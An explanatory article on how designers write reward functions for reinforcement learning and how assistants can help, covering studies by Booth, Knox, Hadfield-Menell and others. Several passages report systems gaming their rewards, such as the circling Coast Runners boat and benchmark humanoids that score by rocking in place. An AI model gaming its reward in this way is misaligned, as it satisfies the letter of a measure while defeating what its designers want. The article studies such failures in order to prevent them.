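# How an AI System Can Help Its Designer Write a Better Reward Function Before Deployment

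## What a reward function is and how designers go wrong without help

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of a system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system such as a robot, a game-playing program or a self-driving car tries out actions and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total of these numbers. The designer, who writes the rule, decides what the system will pursue. Most designers develop a reward function by trial and error, changing it each time the trained system does something they did not want. Researchers have built software that helps with this work before the system goes into use.

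### The basic terms, with a driving example

At each moment, a self-driving car and its surroundings are in some state, which includes the car's position and speed and the positions of other vehicles. The car takes an action, such as braking or steering left, and a new state follows, partly by chance. The standard mathematical description of this is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probabilities of the starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The first four make up the environment.

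A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for every state it gives the probability of each action. One drive under a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The discounted total of reward along a trajectory, its return, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. With γ = 0.5, a reward only ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth. A learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

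Designers usually choose a few features and give each one a weight, rather than write a separate number for every state. Features are measurable properties of behaviour, such as distance covered or distance to other cars. The reward for a step is the weighted sum of the features. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives an example with two features: progress along the road has a weight of +1 and a collision has a weight of −1. A car that makes progress for four steps and then crashes gets a total reward of 4 − 1 = +3, which is higher than the 0 for a car that stays parked.

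The function the designer has written is a proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would produce the behaviour the designer wants in every environment. Researchers usually assume that it exists, but nobody observes it.

Suppose the designer notices the fault and raises the collision penalty to 10. Crashing on the four-step road now totals −6, so staying parked scores higher, and if all the test roads are that short, the reward looks fixed. But on a road where the car can make eleven steps of progress before it crashes, the total is +1, and crashing again scores higher than staying parked. The short roads are the development environments, the situations available for testing before deployment. The long road is a deployment environment, one the car meets in use. It is also an edge case, an environment where optimising the current proxy reward produces behaviour the designer does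 not want.

The regret from such a mistake is the expected true return of the best policy minus that of the policy the proxy leads to. Suppose the true weight on a collision were −1,000, and the car's only options on the long road were staying parked and making the drive that ends in a collision. The best policy would be to stay parked, for a return of 0. The chosen policy would return 11 − 1,000 = −989, so the regret would be 989.

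Only some changes to a reward function affect how it ranks policies. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not, so a designer is choosing the ratios between weights. Knox points out that adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only when all trajectories have the same length. Drives vary in length, so a penalty of 1 for every second on the road, added to encourage promptness, also makes an early crash score higher than a slow arrival unless the collision penalty outweighs the time penalty that crashing avoids.

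### The usual loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a paper that compares automated methods, describes reward design as a cycle of proposing a reward, training a policy on it, evaluating the behaviour, and revising the reward. The designer needs a standard other than the reward to judge the trained policy. Sometimes this is an explicit score, such as the share of trips that end at the destination, but often it is the designer's own opinion of a video of the policy's behaviour.

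Nearly all designers seem to write reward functions by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used it for their most recent reward function. Textbooks offer little other guidance. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found only four paragraphs in the standard introduction to reinforcement learning on how to design a reward when no performance measure exists.

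The loop is slow because every revision requires retraining. Knox and Allievi's group also object to it on principle. They argue that the reward function is part of the problem statement, so a designer who adjusts it until one algorithm performs well has changed the problem to suit a candidate solution. They accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune hints that are kept separate from the true reward and meant only to speed up learning. A designer may also revise the reward when watching the system has changed their understanding of good performance, as long as they change only what the new understanding requires. This second exception allows a lot, because an observer can't easily tell a designer who has learned something about the task from one who is patching a symptom.

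### Reward shaping

A reward that only records success is often too sparse to learn from. A car that receives 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise may drive at random for a very long time before it gets any reward. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy is best. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells the best-known case, from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, and the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The trained boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

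One form of shaping avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ that gives every state a potential, and adds to the reward for each step the difference

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state).

For the car, Φ might be minus the distance to the destination in kilometres. With γ = 1, driving a kilometre closer then adds 1 to the reward and driving a kilometre away subtracts 1, so driving in a full circle adds nothing overall. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a short general proof. In the sum of discounted differences along an endless trajectory, every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the new return is the old return minus Φ(starting state). If two policies start from the same states, their returns shift by the same amount and their order cannot change. The guarantee fails if they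 start from different states.

Designers who shape rewards without this technique have no such protection. Their reward can look successful because they see learning speed up, but they have no way of seeing that the best achievable behaviour has become worse.

### Thirty designers and a very small world

To observe these habits directly, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to think aloud as they worked on the same task. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a gridworld that Singh, Lewis and Barto devised in 2009. An agent moves around a small square grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and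 it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

The domain is useful for research because its score stands in for the true reward, so the experimenters can check what designers normally have to guess. The reward function has just four weights, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Setting the weights to 0 for the hungry states and 1 for the fed states, regardless of thirst, reproduces the score exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from these weights.

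Sessions lasted an hour. Participants chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted their best combination. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 people worked on a 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so the experimenters gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid. Food and water changed corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and the experimenters asked for a reward function that would work in any arrangement.

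Booth and colleagues then tested each submitted reward with value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy directly instead of learning it from experience, so a bad result comes from the reward and the discount factor rather than from poor learning. They counted a reward as valid for an arrangement if its policy scored as well as the policy from the weights 0, 0, 1, 1. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid (83%). With food and water as far apart as possible, 14 were valid (47%), 4 of 12 on the large grid and 10 of 18 on the small one.

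So more than a third of the participants wrote a reward that was right for the easy arrangement and wrong for the hard one. Someone who trained only a few agents could easily have missed the worst arrangement and had no reason to suspect a fault. Booth and colleagues take the result as support for inverse reward design, an approach that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definitive statement of it.

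### Why one agent would never leave the water

Participant 25, or P25, submitted this reward:

| State of the agent | Task's own reward | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under P25's weights is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. We can see why from the domain's rules alone, using rough sums for the small grid with nine steps between water and food.

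An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry. It becomes thirsty on about one step in ten, and the next drink ends its thirst. Its average reward is therefore about 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.17 per step, or 34 over the 200 steps.

Suppose instead that the agent goes for food and has good luck. It walks nine steps hungry but not thirsty, earning 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, and earns another 0.3 on the step when it takes its first bite. On average, thirst returns with the tenth meal. The first nine meals leave the agent fed and not thirsty, earning 9 × 1.0 = 9, and the tenth leaves it fed and thirsty, earning −0.35. It then spends nine steps going back to drink, hungry and thirsty, at −1.0 each. The whole trip takes 29 steps and earns 2.7 + 0.3 + 9 − 0.35 − 9 = 2.65, whereas drinking for 29 steps would have earned about 4.9.

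That trip was a lucky one, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, about 39%. On the other trips the agent must turn back without eating, losing 1.0 on every step of the return. If the food is only three steps from the water, going for food earns more than drinking. A lucky trip then earns 6.85 in 17 steps, compared with about 2.9 for drinking over the same time. Even including the trips cut short by thirst, going for food averages about 0.3 per step, compared with 0.17 for drinking. By these calculations, the fault appears only when the walk is long.

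P25 explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being only hungry is better than being only thirsty, and being both is worst. This ranking makes some sense for single moments. But an agent can stay in the hungry-only state indefinitely and receive 0.3 at each step, whereas it must make a long walk to reach the 1.0 state, where it is neither hungry nor thirsty. The best reward function that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for a version of this domain gives both hungry states slightly negative rewards (−0.05 and −0.01), so the agent gains nothing by waiting at the water.

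Most participants reasoned as P25 did. Booth and colleagues coded the transcripts and found that 83% had set weights by asking how good each state was, while only 30% had mentioned that reward accumulates or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. They conclude that this short-sighted reading of reward was the main cause of the invalid rewards. That explanation fits P25's case well, but as a general account it relies on what people happened to say aloud. It is also incomplete, since 25 people set weights this way and 14 wrote rewards that were valid in the hard arrangement, so at least nine people did both.

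Knowing the principle was not enough either. During the session, P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the agent would gather reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues list for P23 gives that state +0.5, and it fails in the hard arrangement for the reason P23 described.

Participants also shaped their rewards more out of habit than need. All but one did so, though none of them had to.

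### Fitting the reward to the algorithm

A reward can encode the task correctly and still be a poor choice if the designer has tested it with only one learner. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that matches its training data too closely. A reward is overfit to an algorithm and its settings if another reward performs worse with that algorithm and those settings but better across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

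They first showed by computation that this can happen. After removing sets of weights for Hungry-Thirsty that obviously reward staying at the water, they trained ten agents on each of the remaining 5,196 with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. They then repeated the training with a different discount factor (γ) or learning rate. The rankings of the rewards before and after the change barely agreed. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. In one case, agents trained with the weights −1, −1, −1, 0.1 were fed for between 87,000 and 102,000 steps over the whole of training when γ was 0.8, but for between 5,000 and 20,000 when γ was 0.99.

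The filter removed only the obvious failures, so some of this disorder may come from changes in rank among rewards that never encoded the task. A second experiment is less open to that doubt because it used 107 participant-written rewards that were valid in easy arrangements. It compared how four algorithms ranked these rewards, and the correlations between rankings ran from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) averaged 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In thirty further runs, DDQN's average was lower, somewhere between 95,000 and 183,000, but a large gap remained.

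Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy arrangement, 15 (68%) had overfitted. P20, for example, tried the weights (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), with which DDQN averaged 138,092 fed steps, and then submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), with which it averaged 1,031.

To get the 68% figure, Booth and colleagues tested each person's rewards on three standard algorithms instead of the one the person had chosen. They counted a person as overfitting if any reward the person had tried earlier beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps on any of the three. But the bonus depended on how the submitted reward did with the participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may have chosen sensibly given how the bonus was awarded. The result still shows that a designer who keeps revising can discard a reward that works better with other algorithms than the one they keep.

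The study has clear limits, some of which its authors list. It covers one toy domain. Of the 30 participants, 29 were students, seven of them undergraduates, and they had an hour. The task also came with a correct score, whereas in many real problems deciding on the score is the hard part. Designers would probably do worse on those problems, though the study did not test this. On the other hand, a professional with weeks to work and colleagues to consult might catch what P25 missed.

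### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Experienced researchers with plenty of time make similar mistakes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail with help from their authors. They judged that 13 of the 19 used shaping, such as rewarding the car for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising every lane change. A penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The 13 included eight of the ten papers studied in detail, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

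Their most telling test was a simple calculation that compared the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashes the higher return. For example, one that Knox reproduces in the slides gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash.

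The other two rewards ranked the crash below the parked car but failed a test of how much risk they would accept. In a made-up example from the slides, a reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. This order is right, but a car that arrives nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in six trips. Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even point for each of the nine published rewards, converted it into kilometres per collision, and compared it with accident figures for American drivers. Even the strictest reward would approve a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

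Knox and colleagues address the objection that a realistic collision penalty may teach a beginner that the safest thing is not to move, so that it never learns to drive. They answer that a designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward has the right penalty. The estimate for the drunk teenager is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where nobody gets hurt, but the gap is three orders of magnitude, so neither point makes the rewards acceptable. All eight author teams who described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they saw no spectacular loopholes like the circling boat, since designers catch those but miss less obvious errors.

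### What has changed since

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked practitioners this question again, so the 92% from 2023 is still the best figure available. Recent papers repeat that trial and error is the norm, but they rely mostly on that same study. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reviews publications rather than surveying practitioners. It recommends that anyone who rewards a model for a stand-in measure check directly that the measure tracks success.

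Two small experiments do provide some evidence from participants who worked without special help. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, along with an expert's ranking of sample behaviour, and had to pick the one that would train the better agent. Reading a reward function was apparently about as hard as writing one. With no other information, the practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 55% of them did no better than chance.

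The second experiment used a bigger problem. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. For 15 pairs of clips, the five people in the control group could see the return their weights gave each clip and which clip an expert preferred. They changed their weights about 50 times on average, but agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The standard error was also 20 points, as it would be if one participant had succeeded almost completely and the other four had failed. Fifty revisions evidently do not guarantee a usable reward, though five people are too few to show how common failure is.

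Even the reward functions that experts publish as benchmarks can give high scores to bad behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines nine trained policies for simulated humanoids that earned at least 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling in a benchmark called HumanoidBench. Two members of the paper's team watched the humanoids move and found all nine policies unnatural. The team then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward. Two raters from the paper's own team are a small panel, but few people would accept rocking in place as walking or crawling. In another benchmark, for robots that assist patients, a policy scored well at scratching an itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

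An assistant, which may be a robot or software, can help the designer in four ways. It can show the designer environments where the draft may fail, as the far corners would have done for P25. It can offer a choice between several reward functions, so the designer does not have to invent the numbers. It can score a draft against human judgements of behaviour. Or it can write the draft itself for a person to correct.

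## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

Software that picks test environments for a designer, or rewards to compare, needs some account of how the proxy reward relates to the true one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced an account that later methods build on. In the paper's running example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. Her development maps contain only dirt and grass, but after deployment the robot encounters lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that optimises the reward as written may drive straight into it.

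The missing penalty is weak evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava. On her maps, rewards with and without a lava penalty lead to the same behaviour, so testing gave her no reason to prefer either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as an observation about the true reward and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

They compare this with how people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Inverse reward design similarly takes into account which other rewards Alice could have written. The method is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Inverse reward design is usually abbreviated as IRD, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*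 uses the same letters for iterative reward design.

### How likely a designer is to write a given reward

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the development environment, as judged by the true reward. As a formula, the probability that a designer with true weights w\* writes the proxy weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × w\*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the expected total of each feature when a system optimises the proxy in the development environment. Multiplying each total by its true weight and adding the results gives w\*·φ̃, the true return of that behaviour. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the designer picks the better proxy.

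Suppose one proxy leads to behaviour with a true return of 5 and another to behaviour with a true return of 3. The odds that the designer writes the better one are e^(2β) to 1. With β = 0, the designer is equally likely to write either. With β = 1 the odds are about 7 to 1, and with β = 3 they are about 400 to 1.

In the formula, a proxy's probability depends only on the behaviour it produces in the development environment. Two proxies that produce the same behaviour there are equally probable, even if one is the true reward and the other would be disastrous elsewhere.

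### From the written reward to a belief

Bayes' rule turns this designer model around. It starts with a prior belief P(w) about which weights are the true ones and updates it on the proxy:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The normalising term Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φᵥ) over every proxy v the designer could have written, where φᵥ holds the feature totals v would have produced in the development environment.

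Two candidates for Alice's true reward, equally likely a priori, both give −1 for each step, but one gives −10 for lava and the other gives 0. No development map contains lava, so the lava total is zero for the proxy Alice wrote and for every other proxy she might have written. The exponential and Z(w) are therefore the same for both candidates, and the odds stay even. This holds for any value of β, so the proxy doesn't help distinguish the two candidates even if the designer never makes a mistake.

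Now suppose that one development map did have lava, and that the robot could reach the target in 2 steps by crossing one lava square or in 6 steps by going round. For simplicity, Alice has only two proxies to choose from, one that sends the robot across and one that sends it round, and she writes the second. Going round has a true return of −6 under both candidates, so the exponential is the same for both and only Z(w) differs. If lava is worth −10, crossing would have returned −12, and with β = 1 the model gives Alice's choice a probability of 99.8%. If lava is worth 0, crossing would have returned −2, and her choice has a probability of only 1.8%. The belief that lava is harmful therefore rises from 50% to 98%. With β = 0.1, which describes a much less reliable designer, it rises only to 62%.

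In realistic problems, Z(w) takes the most computation. For each term, the computer must solve a planning problem to work out how a system would behave if it optimised that particular proxy. A designer who sets eight weights, with ten possible values for each, has 100 million proxies to choose from, or infinitely many if the weights can take any value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a limited sample of proxies. The other, borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning, replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible trajectories. This is equivalent to treating the proxy as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in the development environment, with more demonstrations for a more reliable designer.

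### Planning when the true reward is uncertain

Suppose Alice's development maps had no lava, so the belief is still at even odds, and the robot now meets the same choice of routes in deployment. The route across the lava takes 2 steps and the route round it takes 6. Three ways of planning give these results:

| Planner | Lava weight it uses | Return for crossing | Return for going round | Choice |
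|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal: takes the proxy as written | 0 | −2 | −6 | Crosses |
| Average: uses the mean of the candidates | −5 | −7 | −6 | Goes round |
| Worst case: uses the least favourable candidate | −10 | −12 | −6 | Goes round |

The average planner goes around the lava, but only by a narrow margin. It would cross if the detour took 8 steps, or if the original map were kept and the probability of harmful lava were below 40%. The worst-case planner does not use the probabilities. As long as −10 remains a candidate, it takes any detour of fewer than 12 steps.

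Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning because maximising expected reward is the same as acting on one reward, the mean, which discards the uncertainty they had calculated. If the belief is accurate, the average planner still has the lowest expected regret by definition. Worst-case planning makes most sense when the belief may be wrong or a loss would be irreversible. If lava turns out to be harmless, though, going round it wastes 4 steps, compared with a regret of 6 for crossing lava that is harmful.

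Planning for the worst case also has a technical problem, because the result can depend on where the designer happened to set zero on the reward scale. Suppose the robot must choose between actions A and B. A scores 5 more than B under one candidate reward and 1 less under the other. If B counts as zero under both candidates, A scores −1 in its worst case and the planner picks B. If A counts as zero, B scores −5 in its worst case and the planner picks A. The lava example avoids this problem because the candidates agree about everything except lava.

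The remedy is to measure every reward from a common reference point. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results using the average features of the behaviour seen in development, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also found it much safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole trajectory, because the computer works with a limited sample of candidate rewards, and any single one is unlikely to give a low value to every kind of terrain.

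### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld version of Alice's problem. The development maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The deployment maps were 5% lava, with the rest divided between dirt and grass in about the same proportions. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava for a literal planner and for worst-case planners using each of the two approximations.

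In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, as in the example above. Another version had two sensors that gave matching readings throughout development, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Suppose the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. During development, the designer could put all the weight on one sensor or split it between them without changing the robot's behaviour. Depending on the split, a lava square could therefore be worth anything from −0.2 to 1, while the real target is always worth 1. The worst-case planner heads for the real target. A literal planner whose proxy relies on the sensor that reads lava as the target may go to the lava if it is closer.

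In two harder versions, the robot received no terrain features. Instead, it received 50 numbers for each square, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The proxy gave the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear formula for the reward to 1,000 sample squares. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and assigned each label its reward.

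When the robot had terrain features, the worst-case planners entered lava less often than the literal planner, and the pattern was much the same with the fitted formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the rates only in a bar chart, so the direction of the result is clearer than its exact size. Every method did much worse with the classifier. It has no label for lava, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava square as the target, and the inference then relies on wrong labels.

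These experiments test the inference and the planning, but they hardly test the assumption about designers. The researchers set the proxy rewards themselves rather than collecting them from human designers, drawing them at random in the simpler versions and fixing them by hand in the harder ones. They also chose their planning method by comparing several on the two simpler tasks, which probably makes the results on those tasks look better than they should. They list studies with human designers as future work, along with rewards that are not weighted sums of features. They do not expect the method to work well if no candidate reward is close to the true one.

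### Writing one reward for each environment

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), a follow-up in which people wrote the rewards, used the same inference to make the designer's work easier. Designers normally look for a single reward that works in every development environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In independent reward design, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the software infers what true reward could explain all of them.

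Simply averaging the weights would not do. Suppose one map contains grass but no gravel, and the designer sets grass to −4 and leaves gravel at 0. On another map, which has gravel but no grass, the designer does the reverse. The averages are −2 and −2, half of what the designer chose in each case where the choice mattered. Inverse reward design gives no weight to the zeros, because they had no effect on behaviour. Ratner and colleagues apply the designer model to each map separately and multiply the results:

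P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, map 1) × P(w̃₂ | w, map 2) × …

The multiplication is valid only if each written reward depends on nothing but the true reward and its own map. This condition fails when a designer copies settings from one map to the next.

The separate rewards may also conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that a conflict between two rewards is a sign that the model behind at least one of them is wrong, which makes multiplying unsafe. In that case, their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, considers a broader range of possible rewards. They found that this balanced caution and usefulness well, both in theory and in a toy environment.

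### The user studies

Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person designed rewards for five gridworld maps in both ways, using sliders to set the weights. The screen showed the route that a hidden true reward would produce, and participants adjusted the sliders until the robot followed it, so they didn't have to decide what the robot should do. The researchers then measured regret on 100 new maps.

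Independent design took less time and led to lower regret. People rated it 5.49 on average for speed and ease, compared with 2.35 for the usual method of designing one reward for all the maps. Everyone used the independent method first, so practice should have favoured the usual method, unless people were tired by then.

In a second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. This time the researchers varied the order, because a pilot had shown strong practice effects. Independent design again did better. Over the two studies, it took 51.4% less time on average, scored 84.6% higher for ease of use and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

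Some of that improvement might have come from the inference alone. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single reward that each person had written for all the environments. This reduced regret in the gridworld, but independent design still did significantly better in both studies. Cautious planning doesn't explain the gain either, since the robot planned with the average reward throughout.

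Three follow-up experiments, with 80 people each, looked for the conditions in which the method helps:

- The researchers varied how many reward functions would produce the desired route on a map. When many would, the designer found one quickly, but it gave little information about the true reward. Independent design reduced regret clearly on these easy maps. On maps where few rewards worked, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant.
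- They varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map. Independent design tended to do better with three or four. With two terrains the trade-off was trivial, and with all five the designer had to set every weight anyway, so the two methods came out about even.
- They varied the number of maps from three to nine. Independent design led to lower regret and felt easier throughout, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five maps.

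In these follow-ups, the average savings fell to 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The two main studies therefore seem to have used problems that suited the method, such as gridworld maps that each left out some of the terrains. A designer with an arbitrary set of environments would probably see smaller savings than in those studies.

Showing people the desired route also removed a large part of a designer's job, which is deciding on the goal. The studies show that separate rewards make it easier to express a known goal, but Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how people decide on one. The method also needs the right environments to start with. It could have helped participant P25 in the Hungry-Thirsty study only if P25 had trained an agent with food and water far apart and seen the agent stay at the water.

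### Recent work on related ideas

No direct extension of inverse reward design from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. The closest work is *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which names inverse reward design as a predecessor and also trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards. But it defines that set as the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy over the behaviour of a reference policy. A designer would have to estimate that correlation instead of β.

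*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, also treats the true reward as uncertain. But it assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, so it leaves out the link between a proxy and the maps its designer had in mind. In inverse reward design, that link is the reason to doubt that Alice's missing lava penalty means she is indifferent to lava.

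### Caution without questions

Inverse reward design makes the robot more careful, but it doesn't improve the reward function. The robot avoids the lava, but Alice's reward function still has no penalty for it. The method has no step for questioning Alice, so nothing prompts her to add one. The robot may also avoid good things because they are unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid a giant pot of gold if it has never encountered one.

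The belief also depends entirely on which behaviour was best in the development environment. A thousand more maps of dirt and grass would not change the robot's belief about lava. Even a map with lava gives limited information. If Alice has the robot take 4 extra steps to avoid a lava square, she probably considers the lava worse than 4 steps, but the robot learns little about whether it is as bad as 20 steps or 1,000. It would still be unsure whether to take a 50-step detour around lava in deployment.

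Still, in the earlier calculation, one map with lava moved the belief from 50% to 98%, so a well-chosen question can be more informative than any amount of routine testing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to handling badly specified rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps their designer model and uses the belief to choose what to ask. A later project, *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, which its author describes on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines such questions with cautious planning and updates the belief after each batch of new environments.

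## Showing the designer environments where the reward may fail

A single map with lava would have shown Alice what her reward lacked. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes an assistant that searches a large collection of development environments for such cases, proposes one, and asks the designer for a reward that works there too. Designers working alone eventually run into many of the same edge cases, some only after deployment. The assistant tries to find them earlier, while the reward is still easy to fix.

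### Reward design as a decision problem

He and Dragan treat the exchange between assistant and designer as a decision problem separate from the robot's own task. Its state consists of the set of environments the designer has worked on so far and the true weights w\*, which stay hidden. The assistant's only action is to add an environment to the set. It then observes the reward the designer writes in response and updates its belief about w\* using the designer model from inverse reward design. The process can start with a few environments that the designer considers typical, or with none.

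The goal is good behaviour after deployment. If φ(w, M) holds the feature totals of the robot's best plan under weights w in environment M, the assistant should choose the environments that maximise

E[w\*·φ(w, M)]

The average is over the deployment environments M and over weights w drawn from the assistant's final belief. The robot plans with these weights, and the score is the true reward of the resulting behavior.

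The assistant can't calculate this, because it has no access to the deployment environments during development. He and Dragan therefore substitute a goal that depends only on the belief, which is to pin down w\* as exactly as possible. A robot that knew w\* and planned perfectly would have no regret anywhere. They measure progress by information gain, the expected fall in the assistant's uncertainty once the designer has answered:

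gain(M) = H(belief now) − E[H(belief after the designer's answer for M)]

H is the entropy over the candidate rewards, −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely candidates. The assistant picks the environment with the largest gain. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two environments that would be informative together but not separately.

### Why a search for information finds failures

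In one example, a car has to move into the left lane, where a slower vehicle is in the way. The assistant considers two candidates for the true reward equally likely. Under the first, the car overtakes the vehicle before merging, and under the second, it drops back and merges behind.

In environment A, vehicles and traffic cones leave the car so little room that it brakes and waits under both candidate rewards. Both candidates predict the designer's answer equally well, so the belief in each stays at 50% and the information gain is 0 bits.

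Environment B has more room, and the two rewards produce different paths. Suppose the designer's answer there points to the right candidate 90% of the time. Whichever answer arrives, one candidate rises to 90% and the other falls to 10%. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so environment B brings a gain of about 0.53 bits. By the same method, and with β = 1, the lava map in Alice's example brings 0.92 bits.

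Suppose the designer's current proxy is the first candidate, so the car overtakes in B. There is a 50% chance that the second candidate is the true reward, in which case B is an edge case and the designer will see the car do something wrong. In A the car can't go wrong, because braking is correct under both candidates. Although the formula for information gain has no term for failure, it favours environments where plausible rewards disagree, and wherever two rewards require different paths, at least one of them is wrong. He and Dragan (2020), in a workshop paper with the same title, already described edge cases as environments where the currently probable rewards contradict each other.

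The designer model also makes the search favour disagreements where the wrong path loses more true return. Under this model with β = 1, the designer answers correctly 90% of the time when the wrong path's true return is about 2.2 points lower than the right path's. When the difference is only 0.5 points, accuracy falls to 62% and the information gain drops to 0.04 bits.

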